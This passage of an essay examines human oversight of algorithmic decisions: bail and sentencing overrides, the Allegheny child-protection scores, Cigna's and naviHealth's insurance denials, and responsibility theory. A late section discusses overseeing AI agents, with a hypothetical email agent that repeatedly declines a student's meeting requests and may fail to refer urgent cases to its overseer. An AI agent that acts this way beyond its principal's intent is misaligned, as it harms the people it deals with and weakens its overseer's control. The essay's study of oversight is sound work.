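To apply this condition, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong, which is easy in an experiment with planted errors but hard in a court. An American judge may decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and in many places an algorithm predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. If the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

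Simple comparisons can therefore go badly wrong. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia, where software recommends alternatives to jail for people it scores as low-risk. About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges followed such a recommendation, compared with 25.71% when judges jailed them anyway. The lead author, Yi-Jen Ho, concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending.

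That could be right, since jail may make people more likely to reoffend. But the judges may have jailed people who were more dangerous than their scores suggested. The higher rate would then be evidence that the judges had noticed something the software missed. The two raw percentages are compatible with both explanations, so they can't establish whether the overrides were harmful or perceptive.

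One solution is to randomise whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) did this with bail decisions in Wisconsin. The share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail should be about the same in both random groups. So if a smaller share of one group was released without bail and stayed out of trouble, the judge must have imposed bail unnecessarily on a larger share of that group. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the groups' rates of unnecessary bail, but not the rate in either group.

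A second solution uses differences in how lenient judges are. If courts assign cases more or less at random, and one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, those defendants' behavior shows how people with such scores behave in general, including the ones stricter judges would have detained. Few judges are that lenient, so researchers plot release rates against misconduct rates across many judges and extend the line to the point where everyone is released. This method relies on the trend continuing beyond the observed data, but it avoids assuming that detained defendants are just like released ones.

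### Bail judges in two places

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used the second method in a large mid-Atlantic city. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

Some of these overrides might only show that a judge is more lenient or stricter than the algorithm's designers. To account for this, the study compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who only prefers a different release rate will match the algorithm, while one who ranks defendants differently will do better or worse depending on whether her ranking is more accurate.

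On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The study estimates that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that nearly 70% of judges could have done better by flipping a coin. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Every judge received a report containing most of these facts, including details of the charges and sometimes a note from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the aggravating factors that officers had noted. In a survey, the weaker judges also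 attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. They resemble the caseworker whose overrides depend on her mood. Their reaction is slightly less arbitrary, since a violent crime is a reminder of what can go wrong, but someone else's crime doesn't make the next defendant more dangerous.

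An approaching election can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The recommendations hadn't temporarily become more accurate, so the judges' willingness to override them must have depended on something other than accuracy.

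This is strong evidence that many experienced professionals override badly, but the estimates for particular judges are mostly too imprecise to show which ones belong to the 10%. A court that wanted to restrict only the weaker judges would have trouble identifying them.

The results of the Wisconsin trial are more favorable to human judgment. The trial, held in Dane County, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors drawn from their age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data.

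According to counts in an earlier version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, the judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge couldn't see the recommendation and 24.5% when the judge could. In both groups, most of the disagreements were cases where the formula called for cash bail and the judge didn't require it.

Seeing the formula's recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. A decision counted as wrong if it required bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or did not require it from someone who was later arrested. But the judge did better than the formula would have done alone, mainly because the formula would have imposed unnecessary bail on many more people. Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, was also too harsh when given the same information.

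This result also depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge is clearly preferable to the formula if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried. Someone who cares only about preventing new crimes therefore can't use this trial to argue for either the judge or the formula.

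The two studies measure performance differently, which partly explains why the judge in Dane County beat the formula while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm. The mid-Atlantic study compares judges with the algorithm at equal release rates, so it ignores any harshness in the algorithm's recommendations. The Dane County study counts harshness in the formula's recommendations as error.

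The tools also differed in quality. The algorithm that the mid-Atlantic city developed on local defendants predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated methods. In Dane County, the scores sorted people poorly. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the summary of the trial's final report, found that people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. As the break-even condition implies, a tool that is often wrong is easier to improve on.

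The final report also suggests that bail decisions may have little effect on crime. Officials who saw the scores changed some of their decisions, but 28% of defendants in their cases were accused of new crimes, compared with 27% in the other cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even perfect overrides would hardly have changed the crime rate, though they could have spared some people from having to raise bail money.

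### Overriding for reasons other than error

The bail studies can count errors because the law gives judges a narrow aim. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Sentencing has several aims, so a judge may depart from a risk score without thinking it is wrong.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing. The scores affected judges' decisions. In the 2019 working paper, they compared nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation with those just above it, who should otherwise have been similar. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative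 to jail received one. The published study found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, and the working paper traces much of this to age. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to get high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they think young offenders are less to blame. In the working paper's simulations, full compliance would have raised the chance of incarceration for offenders under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. With judges free to depart, the increase was about 4 points.

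A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree that he is likely to reoffend. She overrides the score for a reason, arguably a good one, but she doesn't correct an error in the prediction. Overrides like this form an understandable pattern in Fischer's sense, but they would still count as false alarms in a study that measured only reoffending. H and F make sense only if people agree on what the right output would have been.

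Other aims may account for some of the mid-Atlantic judges' overrides, but probably not for most of the difference. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, and that earlier studies therefore exaggerated how badly judges predict risk. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analyzed age groups separately and when they changed the definition of misconduct.

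The benefits office is more like a bail court than a sentencing court in this respect, because whether a claimant earned certain wages is a question of fact. Still, a caseworker who thinks the flag is right might release a payment because the claimant is about to be evicted. An office that counts this as a mistake assumes the law gives caseworkers no discretion over hardship, which may or may not be true.

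Race is harder to defend as a reason for an override. In the Virginia courts where the scores had the most influence, Stevenson and Doleac's working paper found that judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University reports that judges also declined to follow lenient recommendations more often for Black offenders, who received alternatives to jail 6% less often than similar white offenders and jail terms that averaged a month longer. Albright (2023) also found that lenient recommendations to bail judges widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, although the abstract of a later version omits this result.

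A gap of this kind doesn't by itself prove prejudice, because a judge might be reacting to something in the file that the score leaves out and that is more common in one group. But this explanation fits poorly with the mid-Atlantic survey, in which the judges who gave race more importance were also worse at predicting misconduct.

Overrides can also depend on who will get the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a June 2011 change in Kentucky's bail policy. Judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. The new policy added an explicit recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but did not change how risk was calculated.

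Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for these defendants. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring, so part of this rise may come from new information. Albright estimates that judges had been using the predictions in about 80% of cases before the change, and that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. Lenient decisions became about 15 percentage points more common even for people whose low risk was obvious because they were charged with minor offences and had no risk factors.

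Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to a judge, because whoever designed it takes some of the blame for a bad outcome. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since judges might also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. Under either explanation, judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about many of the defendants.

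*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes from the research on courts that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges therefore don't seem to rubber-stamp the algorithms' recommendations, but most of the evidence suggests that their overrides don't reliably correct the algorithms' errors.

### Staff who caught faulty scores

Some of the best evidence in favour of overseers comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer reports of child abuse and neglect decide whether to have the family investigated. An algorithm gives them a risk score based on county records. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores, and staff went on making decisions without knowing about it.

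De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated what the scores should have been and reported the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The fault made this easier to measure, because the researchers could compare each displayed score with a corrected one and didn't need to know what would have happened to families nobody investigated.

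Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms therefore looks too broad. The staff in Allegheny County had training and experience in this work. They had also heard the caller's allegations, which the algorithm didn't use, and could look up the family's history themselves. A score that clashed badly with what they knew would have looked odd to them.

The errors in Allegheny County were also ones a person could find, because the correct score followed from records that already existed. By contrast, when a bail algorithm recommends releasing someone who is then arrested, it may have made the best prediction available. Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. If nothing in the file could have revealed what the defendant would do, no judge could have recognised the error at the time.

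The merged records in the benefits office are an error of this second kind. If the caseworker can open both people's files, she is in much the same position as the Allegheny staff. If her screen shows only a total for the claimant's wages, she is worse off than a bail judge, who at least has a report to read.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 paper by Cheng and colleagues, compared four years of decisions by the same county's staff with what the algorithm alone would have produced. The difference between the shares of Black and white children whose cases led to an investigation would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, and the staff reduced it to 9%. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they took to be the algorithm's limits. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions,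 and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed. Still, discretion doesn't always widen racial gaps the way it seems to have done in Virginia.

Overseers can also benefit from a score without following it more closely. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in which teams deciding which reports to investigate saw a risk score for some reports and not for others. Children whose reports were shown with scores later had fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the teams' decisions didn't match the scores any better. The teams' notes suggest that they focused more on details of the allegation that the algorithm hadn't used. Measuring only how often the teams agreed with the algorithm would not have shown this benefit.

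### Results across many tasks

Courts and child-protection agencies are unusual workplaces, so evidence from a wider range of tasks is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

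The average conceals an important difference, because the combination beat both people and the AI on tasks where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) also stress this difference in *Humanwashing*. Combinations tended to lose performance when people were making decisions and gain it when they were creating something, such as text.

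This matters for oversight because, without an overseer, the machine would usually act alone. If people and the machine together do worse than the machine alone, the people must have changed more right answers than wrong ones, at least in yes-or-no tasks. The pattern roughly fits the break-even condition, since a more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. It also suggests that an overseer who helps today could do harm once the provider improves the system, unless she becomes more selective about when to override it.

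The average may not apply directly to working overseers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical study, participants attended a single session, had no practice and made about 30 decisions without learning whether they were right. Only ten of the studies included conditions with such feedback.

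In studies without feedback, human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, by about 0.17 standard deviations. With feedback they tended to do better, by about 0.12. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is tentative. That evidence is stronger for studies in which the AI explained its output, where combinations did worse by 0.31 without feedback and better by about 0.30 with it, though the second figure is quite uncertain. One plausible reason is that people can't learn which explanations to distrust until they find out which answers were wrong.

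None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary it. Feedback also has to be accurate and reasonably prompt to be much use. In three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to rely on a better-performing AI only if they had informative signals.

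Many overseers learn about only one kind of mistake they make, for the same reason that researchers struggle to measure overrides. A bail judge may hear about the people she released who were arrested again, but she never learns which of the people she detained would have stayed out of trouble. A caseworker may hear from claimants whose payments she wrongly stopped, if they know how to complain, while the fraudulent payments she approved go unnoticed. This feedback would tend to make the judge harsher and the caseworker more lenient, without making either better at telling when the machine is wrong.

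## Time, authority and the cost of disagreeing

A caseworker who is good at telling wrong flags from right ones may still let a wrong one through. She may have had no time to open the file or no access to it, her view may have had no effect on the decision, or she may have faced severe consequences for disagreeing. These obstacles excuse her to different degrees. If an obstacle kept her from checking the flag or seeing the reason against it, she may be fully excused. If she only faced bad consequences for overriding the flag, she could still have acted on what she saw, so she usually remains responsible, though perhaps less to blame.

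### How many files she can open

Let T be the working time an overseer has, N the number of cases she must clear in that time, and t the time a real check takes. Even if she spends no time at all on the cases she doesn't check, the largest share she can examine is

f = T / (N × t)

or all of them, if the formula gives more than 1.

The caseworker with forty flags to clear before lunch has about four hours, or six minutes a flag. Suppose a real check takes fifteen minutes, because she has to open two people's wage records and compare them. Then f, the share of flags she can check, is 240 / (40 × 15), or 40%. She can check sixteen flags and has to click through the other twenty-four without checking them.

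This limits her hit rate. If she catches three quarters of the errors in the files she opens, and can't tell in advance which files to open, she will catch 30% of all the errors. A training course that taught her to catch every error in an open file would raise her hit rate only to 40%, unless she also learned to check faster or to pick the right files. A manager who saw only the 30% figure might send her on the course without knowing about this limit.

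She could instead give every file six minutes. She might then catch the odd address in most of them but not have time to compare the two wage records. So a shortage of time can remove her chance to check some flags or weaken her receptivity to errors in all of them, depending on how she responds.

She could have checked any one of the forty flags, but not all of them. Saying that she could have checked a particular flag is therefore a weak accusation, since the same is true of every flag she skipped. She is still responsible for how she chose which flags to check. Lack of time would not excuse skipping the claimants with foreign surnames.

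The caseworker who stopped reading around the tenth flag is harder to judge. She had time for six more files, and thirty were left. Picking six at random would have given her a one in five chance of reaching the merged records. She is to blame for reading too little, but it's much less clear that she is responsible for this suspension, which would probably have happened anyway. If she always works through the queue in order, her responsibility depends on whether the merged records were twelfth or thirtieth, which seems odd.

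### Three thousand denials a day

The American health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) that checks whether Cigna accepts the diagnosis on a claim for the test or treatment billed. If it doesn't, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum saw internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that fifty denials took about ten seconds.

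At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. If a real check took ten minutes, 100 hours would be enough for 600 claims. Some of the denials may therefore have been reviewed carefully, but no more than about one in 500.

The ten minutes are an assumption, though there is some evidence that ordinary insurance reviews take that long. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that when another insurer, UnitedHealthcare, tested software to assist its reviewers, the average review became six to ten minutes shorter. Without the software, the reviews must have taken longer than that. Cigna's claims may have been simpler, since PxDx mostly covers tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars.

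One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. In an eight-hour day, that doctor could have spent ten minutes each on 48 claims, or 1.6% of the day's denials. At one minute per claim, the share would be 16%.

Cigna could have hired more doctors. Doing 300,000 checks at ten minutes each would occupy roughly 150 doctors full-time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team behind PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors and wouldn't be efficient.

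Another of ProPublica's examples supports his point about cost. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would let it deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, so the saving probably depended on nobody reviewing the claims individually. When properly reviewing a claim costs more than paying it, an organisation that wants to save money will either pay it or deny it without reading it.

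Cigna disputes much of this. The company told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, and that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its court filings, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Patients have sued Cigna, partly because their policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, since they used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), rejected this reading of the policies. It held that an algorithm's decision doesn't become a medical director's decision just because the director "pushes the button". It also thought that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't be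 overseeing the algorithm.

At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' main allegations were true, and it dismissed several of their other claims. It has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the trial is set for 30 November 2027.

If the records are accurate, a doctor with 3,000 denials to sign in a day had time to check almost none of them. That excuses the doctor for missing a particular mistake, such as the denial of a blood test for vitamin D deficiency that an outside reviewer later found medically necessary. It is a weaker excuse for signing, because the doctor knows whether she has looked at the patient's records, and she has guidance control of her signature even if she has no way to find the error.

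### Access to the file

More time would not help an overseer who can't open the records. If the caseworker has no login for the tax file, she won't find an error that shows up only there, even if she has all morning to check one flag. She isn't receptive to errors of that kind at all, and unless she is to blame for lacking the login, she is fully excused for missing them.

Cigna's medical directors may have faced both obstacles. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors didn't see patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims the system sent for denial lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender. A doctor who paused over one of these claims would have had little information to judge it by.

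An overseer can often get the file, but slowly. Suppose the tax office takes two days to answer the caseworker's request. At a gate, the claimant keeps receiving money while the caseworker waits. With a switch, the system stops the payment long before the record arrives, so the caseworker has no useful access to it.

An overseer usually knows when she can't see the evidence, and she can tell someone. If the caseworker has accepted flags for a year without mentioning that her screen doesn't show the wage records, she may be responsible for not reporting it, even though she couldn't have recognised any of the errors. Whether it was reasonable to expect her to speak up depends on how her managers treat people who do.

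### Authority to depart from the output

The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, but formal authority may make no difference in practice. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator can observe whether an overseer was assigned and trained but can't easily verify that she is able to override the system.

The best-documented dispute about such authority concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home. It compares the patient with six million others in a database. Its developer, naviHealth, manages this care for several insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020.

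In *Finalist*, the STAT journalists Ross and Herman (2023) describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Her medical notes showed she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found it owed her thousands of dollars.

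Case managers at naviHealth had little room to depart from such predictions. In 2022 their target was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and in 2023 the company narrowed it to 1%, according to STAT's reporting as reproduced by the AI Incident Database. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, that reduced the margin from about twelve hours to about four.

The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* entry describes the 1% as an overall target, so a manager could perhaps have balanced a long stay against short ones. Suppose she had thirty patients, each with a predicted stay of fifteen days. She would have four and a half extra days for all of them, and if one needed an extra week, she would miss the target unless others left early.

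Some employees argued that patients needed more time. But the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) recounts. An employee in that position has noticed the problem and reacted to it, but the payment stops anyway. She is fully excused for the result because nothing she could reasonably do would change it.

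The physician, by contrast, has the authority to extend the stay, and a colleague has just told him why he should. Unless he faces the same pressure as the case manager, he cannot claim that he didn't know or had no power to act.

NaviHealth told STAT that it uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions. A class action in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota may test this claim. The judge let the contract claims proceed because the policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but it required UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care. In May,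 the court reset the timetable for discovery and class certification in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

### Paying for an override

The discipline records matter because they may show the consequences of disagreeing. Case managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs. One, Amber Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. According to The Hospitalist, the lawsuit alleges that the company disciplined employees who didn't follow the predictions closely.

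On Fischer's account, a threat like this doesn't remove guidance control, because his standard for reactivity is low. A case manager meets the standard if she would defy the target for a patient likely to die at home, even if she gives in when a patient only needs help getting dressed. She is therefore responsible for giving in. But she may deserve very little blame, and perhaps none if losing her job would mean losing her home.

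Having to fill in a form is a much weaker excuse. Suppose the caseworker can accept a flag with one click but needs ten minutes to write a justification if she overrides it. If 5% of flags are wrong, the sixteen files she has time to read will contain fewer than one error on average. The forms would therefore take less than ten minutes of a typical morning and would hardly reduce the number of files she can check. Their main effect is to make her require stronger evidence before overriding a flag.

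A higher threshold for disagreeing can help when the system is usually right. Having to write down a reason may make an overseer more selective in the right way, because it's easier to do when she has found a second employer in the file than when she has only a hunch. So it's sometimes reasonable to ask for a reason only when she disagrees, though the office then doesn't learn why she accepted the other flags.

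This defense doesn't work for the naviHealth target, because a case manager who extended a stay for a good reason moved just as far from the target as one who extended it by mistake. Penalizing people for disagreeing, whether or not they are right, discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. It may discourage the good ones more if conscientious people find problems more often.

Pressure not to disagree can also weaken receptivity over time. If the caseworker knows she won't dare to override the machine, she has little reason to open the file. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that scarce time, productivity targets and the approval of superiors make it rational to rely on the machine, and that people gradually get worse at detecting errors. Spatola, a social psychologist, reports finding that people relied more over time on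 systems that gave them direct answers, and were then less able to spot even obvious mistakes. The article is an opinion piece that gives no figures, so it's hard to say how large the effect is.

If Spatola is right, an overseer who sees errors but is afraid to act on them may eventually stop seeing them. Her employer could then truthfully say that nobody prevented her from overriding the flag. If we trace her responsibility back to when she stopped looking, she has a much better excuse than wanting to leave early, because looking had become pointless.

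### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate doesn't prove that overseers are rubber-stamping. Here are two imaginary offices that each review 1,000 flags:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 19 | 12 |
| Right flags overridden | 1 | 8 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong flags left in place | 1 | 188 |

Office A's staff catch almost every error, while Office B's staff catch 6% of them and two in five of their overrides are mistakes. The override rate can't distinguish the two offices, but an independent team could by investigating 100 randomly chosen accepted flags from each. It would expect to find about 19 wrong flags in Office B and probably none in Office A.

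Denial rates are ambiguous in the same way. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care such as nursing-home stays in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. One model the company tested made reviews faster and refusals more common. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. But reviewers may instead have been deferring to a model that was too strict, and without an independent check of the refused requests, either explanation is possible.

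Successful appeals are limited evidence of wrongful denials because few people appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials. ProPublica reports that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna with the concern that PxDx makes patients pay for care their insurance should cover. She relied on figures for a different kind of denial, about 80% of which were overturned on appeal.

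Suppose patients appealed 5% of denials and won 80% of those appeals. Then 4% of all denials were wrong, 1% were right, and nobody has re-examined the other 95%, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 4% and 99%. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the true share is likely well below 80%, but the appeals alone can't show how far below.

Logs of what overseers open are mostly useful for identifying cases that nobody checked. A caseworker who never opened a file can't have checked it, but one who had it open for ten minutes may not have been reading it. It also helps to see how override rates respond when conditions change. If the system suddenly becomes less accurate, careful overseers should override it more often, as the child-protection staff in Allegheny County did when a fault corrupted their risk scores. If overrides fall when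 managers tighten a target, and the system is no more accurate, the overseers must be responding to the target. UnitedHealth's records might show whether that happened when naviHealth tightened its target from 3% to 1%.

### Agents that act faster than people can read

Human overseers have much less time for each decision when the system is an AI agent, which pursues a goal by taking many actions itself, such as sending messages or changing files. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, taking dozens of these actions an hour.

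If an agent handles forty emails an hour and its overseer needs three minutes to check each one, she will spend two hours reviewing every hour of its work. She would be better off answering the emails herself. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and she spends even thirty seconds checking each one, she can review only 20% of them. She can make the agent wait for her approval, but it will then work at a fifth of its speed, and she will be under constant pressure to approve actions faster.

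Even checking every action wouldn't be enough. An agent acting for a professor might decline a student's request for a meeting because the professor has a deadline, and do so again the next week for an equally good reason. After two months of this, the student has had no supervision, although the professor would have approved each refusal. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing single actions defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns reveals some harms only after they have happened.

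They propose that people do much of the oversight in advance. The professor would write down the rules, limits and values the agent must work within, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise the rules. She might decide, for example, that it may never decline the same student twice in a row. Such a rule can cover thousands of actions she will never see, and she can write it without a queue of requests waiting.

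Her time still limits how many of the agent's questions she can consider. If it takes 600 actions an hour and refers 5% of them to her, she gets thirty questions an hour, and at two minutes each they fill the hour. She has to set conditions for referral that fit the time she has, or she will end up approving actions without reading the questions. The agent also has to recognise when a condition applies. If it mistakes a student's plea for help for a routine request, it won't ask her, and she will have no reason to look.

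Her control over any one message is then quite indirect. She may be asleep when the agent sends it, so her control depends on the rules she wrote and how closely the agent follows them. Baum and colleagues conclude that she is answerable for the result whether or not she was at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. This means that she owes the student an explanation, but not necessarily that she deserves blame. If she wrote a sensible rule and the agent broke it in a way she couldn't have foreseen, she may have a good explanation.

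## Who is blamed when nobody intervenes

A person who has to explain what an AI system did may also have to pay for the harm, even if they don't deserve blame for it. So when the benefits system wrongly stops a payment and nobody releases it, one person may have caused the loss, another may deserve the blame, and a third may have to compensate the claimant.

Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, imagine that you slap someone during a conversation because of a condition that causes sudden seizures. You caused the slap, but blaming you would be inappropriate because you had no control over it. The person you slapped can still fairly ask why you did it, and if she is badly hurt, you ought to help her once you regain control of yourself. Similarly, the benefits office may owe the claimant an explanation and her money even if no caseworker did anything wrong.

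### Results that would have happened anyway

Even who caused the loss can be unclear. Suppose three caseworkers separately review each large suspension, and the payment stops if at least two accept the flag. All three accept a wrong flag without reading the file. If only one of them had overridden it, the payment would still have stopped. Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it is sensitive to what she does, so on their rule none of the three seems responsible.

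Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case with the same structure, in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. Van de Poel and Sand find it wrong to say that nobody is responsible, and suggest a weaker requirement, that the person's act makes a difference in at least one scenario. Each caseworker meets this requirement, since her override would have been decisive if one of the others had also overridden the flag.

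They admit that this condition may be too weak. The caseworker whose supervisor undoes every override would meet it, because her override would work if the supervisor were on holiday.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an existing model that sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her act decisive. For each of the three caseworkers N is 1, so each one's responsibility is one half. These values add up to more than one, so they aren't shares of a fixed total. That seems right, because a caseworker doesn't become less careless when a colleague is careless too.

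### Being given the job and taking responsibility

Suppose the office appoints the caseworker as overseer, sends her on a course and has her sign a statement that she is accountable for the system's decisions. Fischer's ownership condition requires her to have taken responsibility for the mechanism that leads to her actions. Does signing the statement meet that condition?

Van de Poel and Sand explain that, for Fischer and Ravizza, taking responsibility means coming to see oneself as a fair target of praise and blame, which people normally do while growing up. An adult caseworker has usually taken responsibility for her ordinary deliberation and habits long before she joins the office, so the form adds little.

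The form also doesn't give her ownership of the process that raised the flag. That process is software that other people built and that she can't change. She can still own the way she checks flags.

The form can still assign her a task. Van de Poel and Sand call the obligation to see to it that something happens "forward-looking responsibility". They argue that when others assign someone responsibility for a thing she doesn't yet control, it becomes a moral responsibility only if she voluntarily accepts it, or at least the task that comes with it. A caseworker who applied for the post knowing what it involved has done so, but it's doubtful that she has if her manager added oversight to her duties later and she couldn't afford to resign.

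Her acceptance alone doesn't make it fair for the office to hold her to the result. Van de Poel and Sand think others can properly assign someone such a responsibility only if she knows a feasible way to bring the result about and can monitor and intervene well enough to ensure it under normal circumstances. The director of a bus company can see to it that passengers travel safely by hiring qualified drivers and having the buses inspected, even though she can't prevent an accident in a storm. A caseworker with forty flags and time to check sixteen will miss errors under normal circumstances. The office can fairly make her responsible for checking sixteen files, but not for getting all forty decisions right.

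People can also take on responsibility for things they don't yet control. In van de Poel and Sand's example, a resident worried about dangerous traffic takes responsibility for making her neighbourhood safer, and runs for the city council to get the power she needs. A caseworker who promises to protect claimants from wrong flags likewise commits herself to seeking the time and file access she lacks. She can be to blame for never asking for them. But taking on such a responsibility is reasonable only if she has reason to believe she can gain the control. An employer that has refused every request for file access can't cite her promise when a wrong flag gets through.

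### The moral crumple zone

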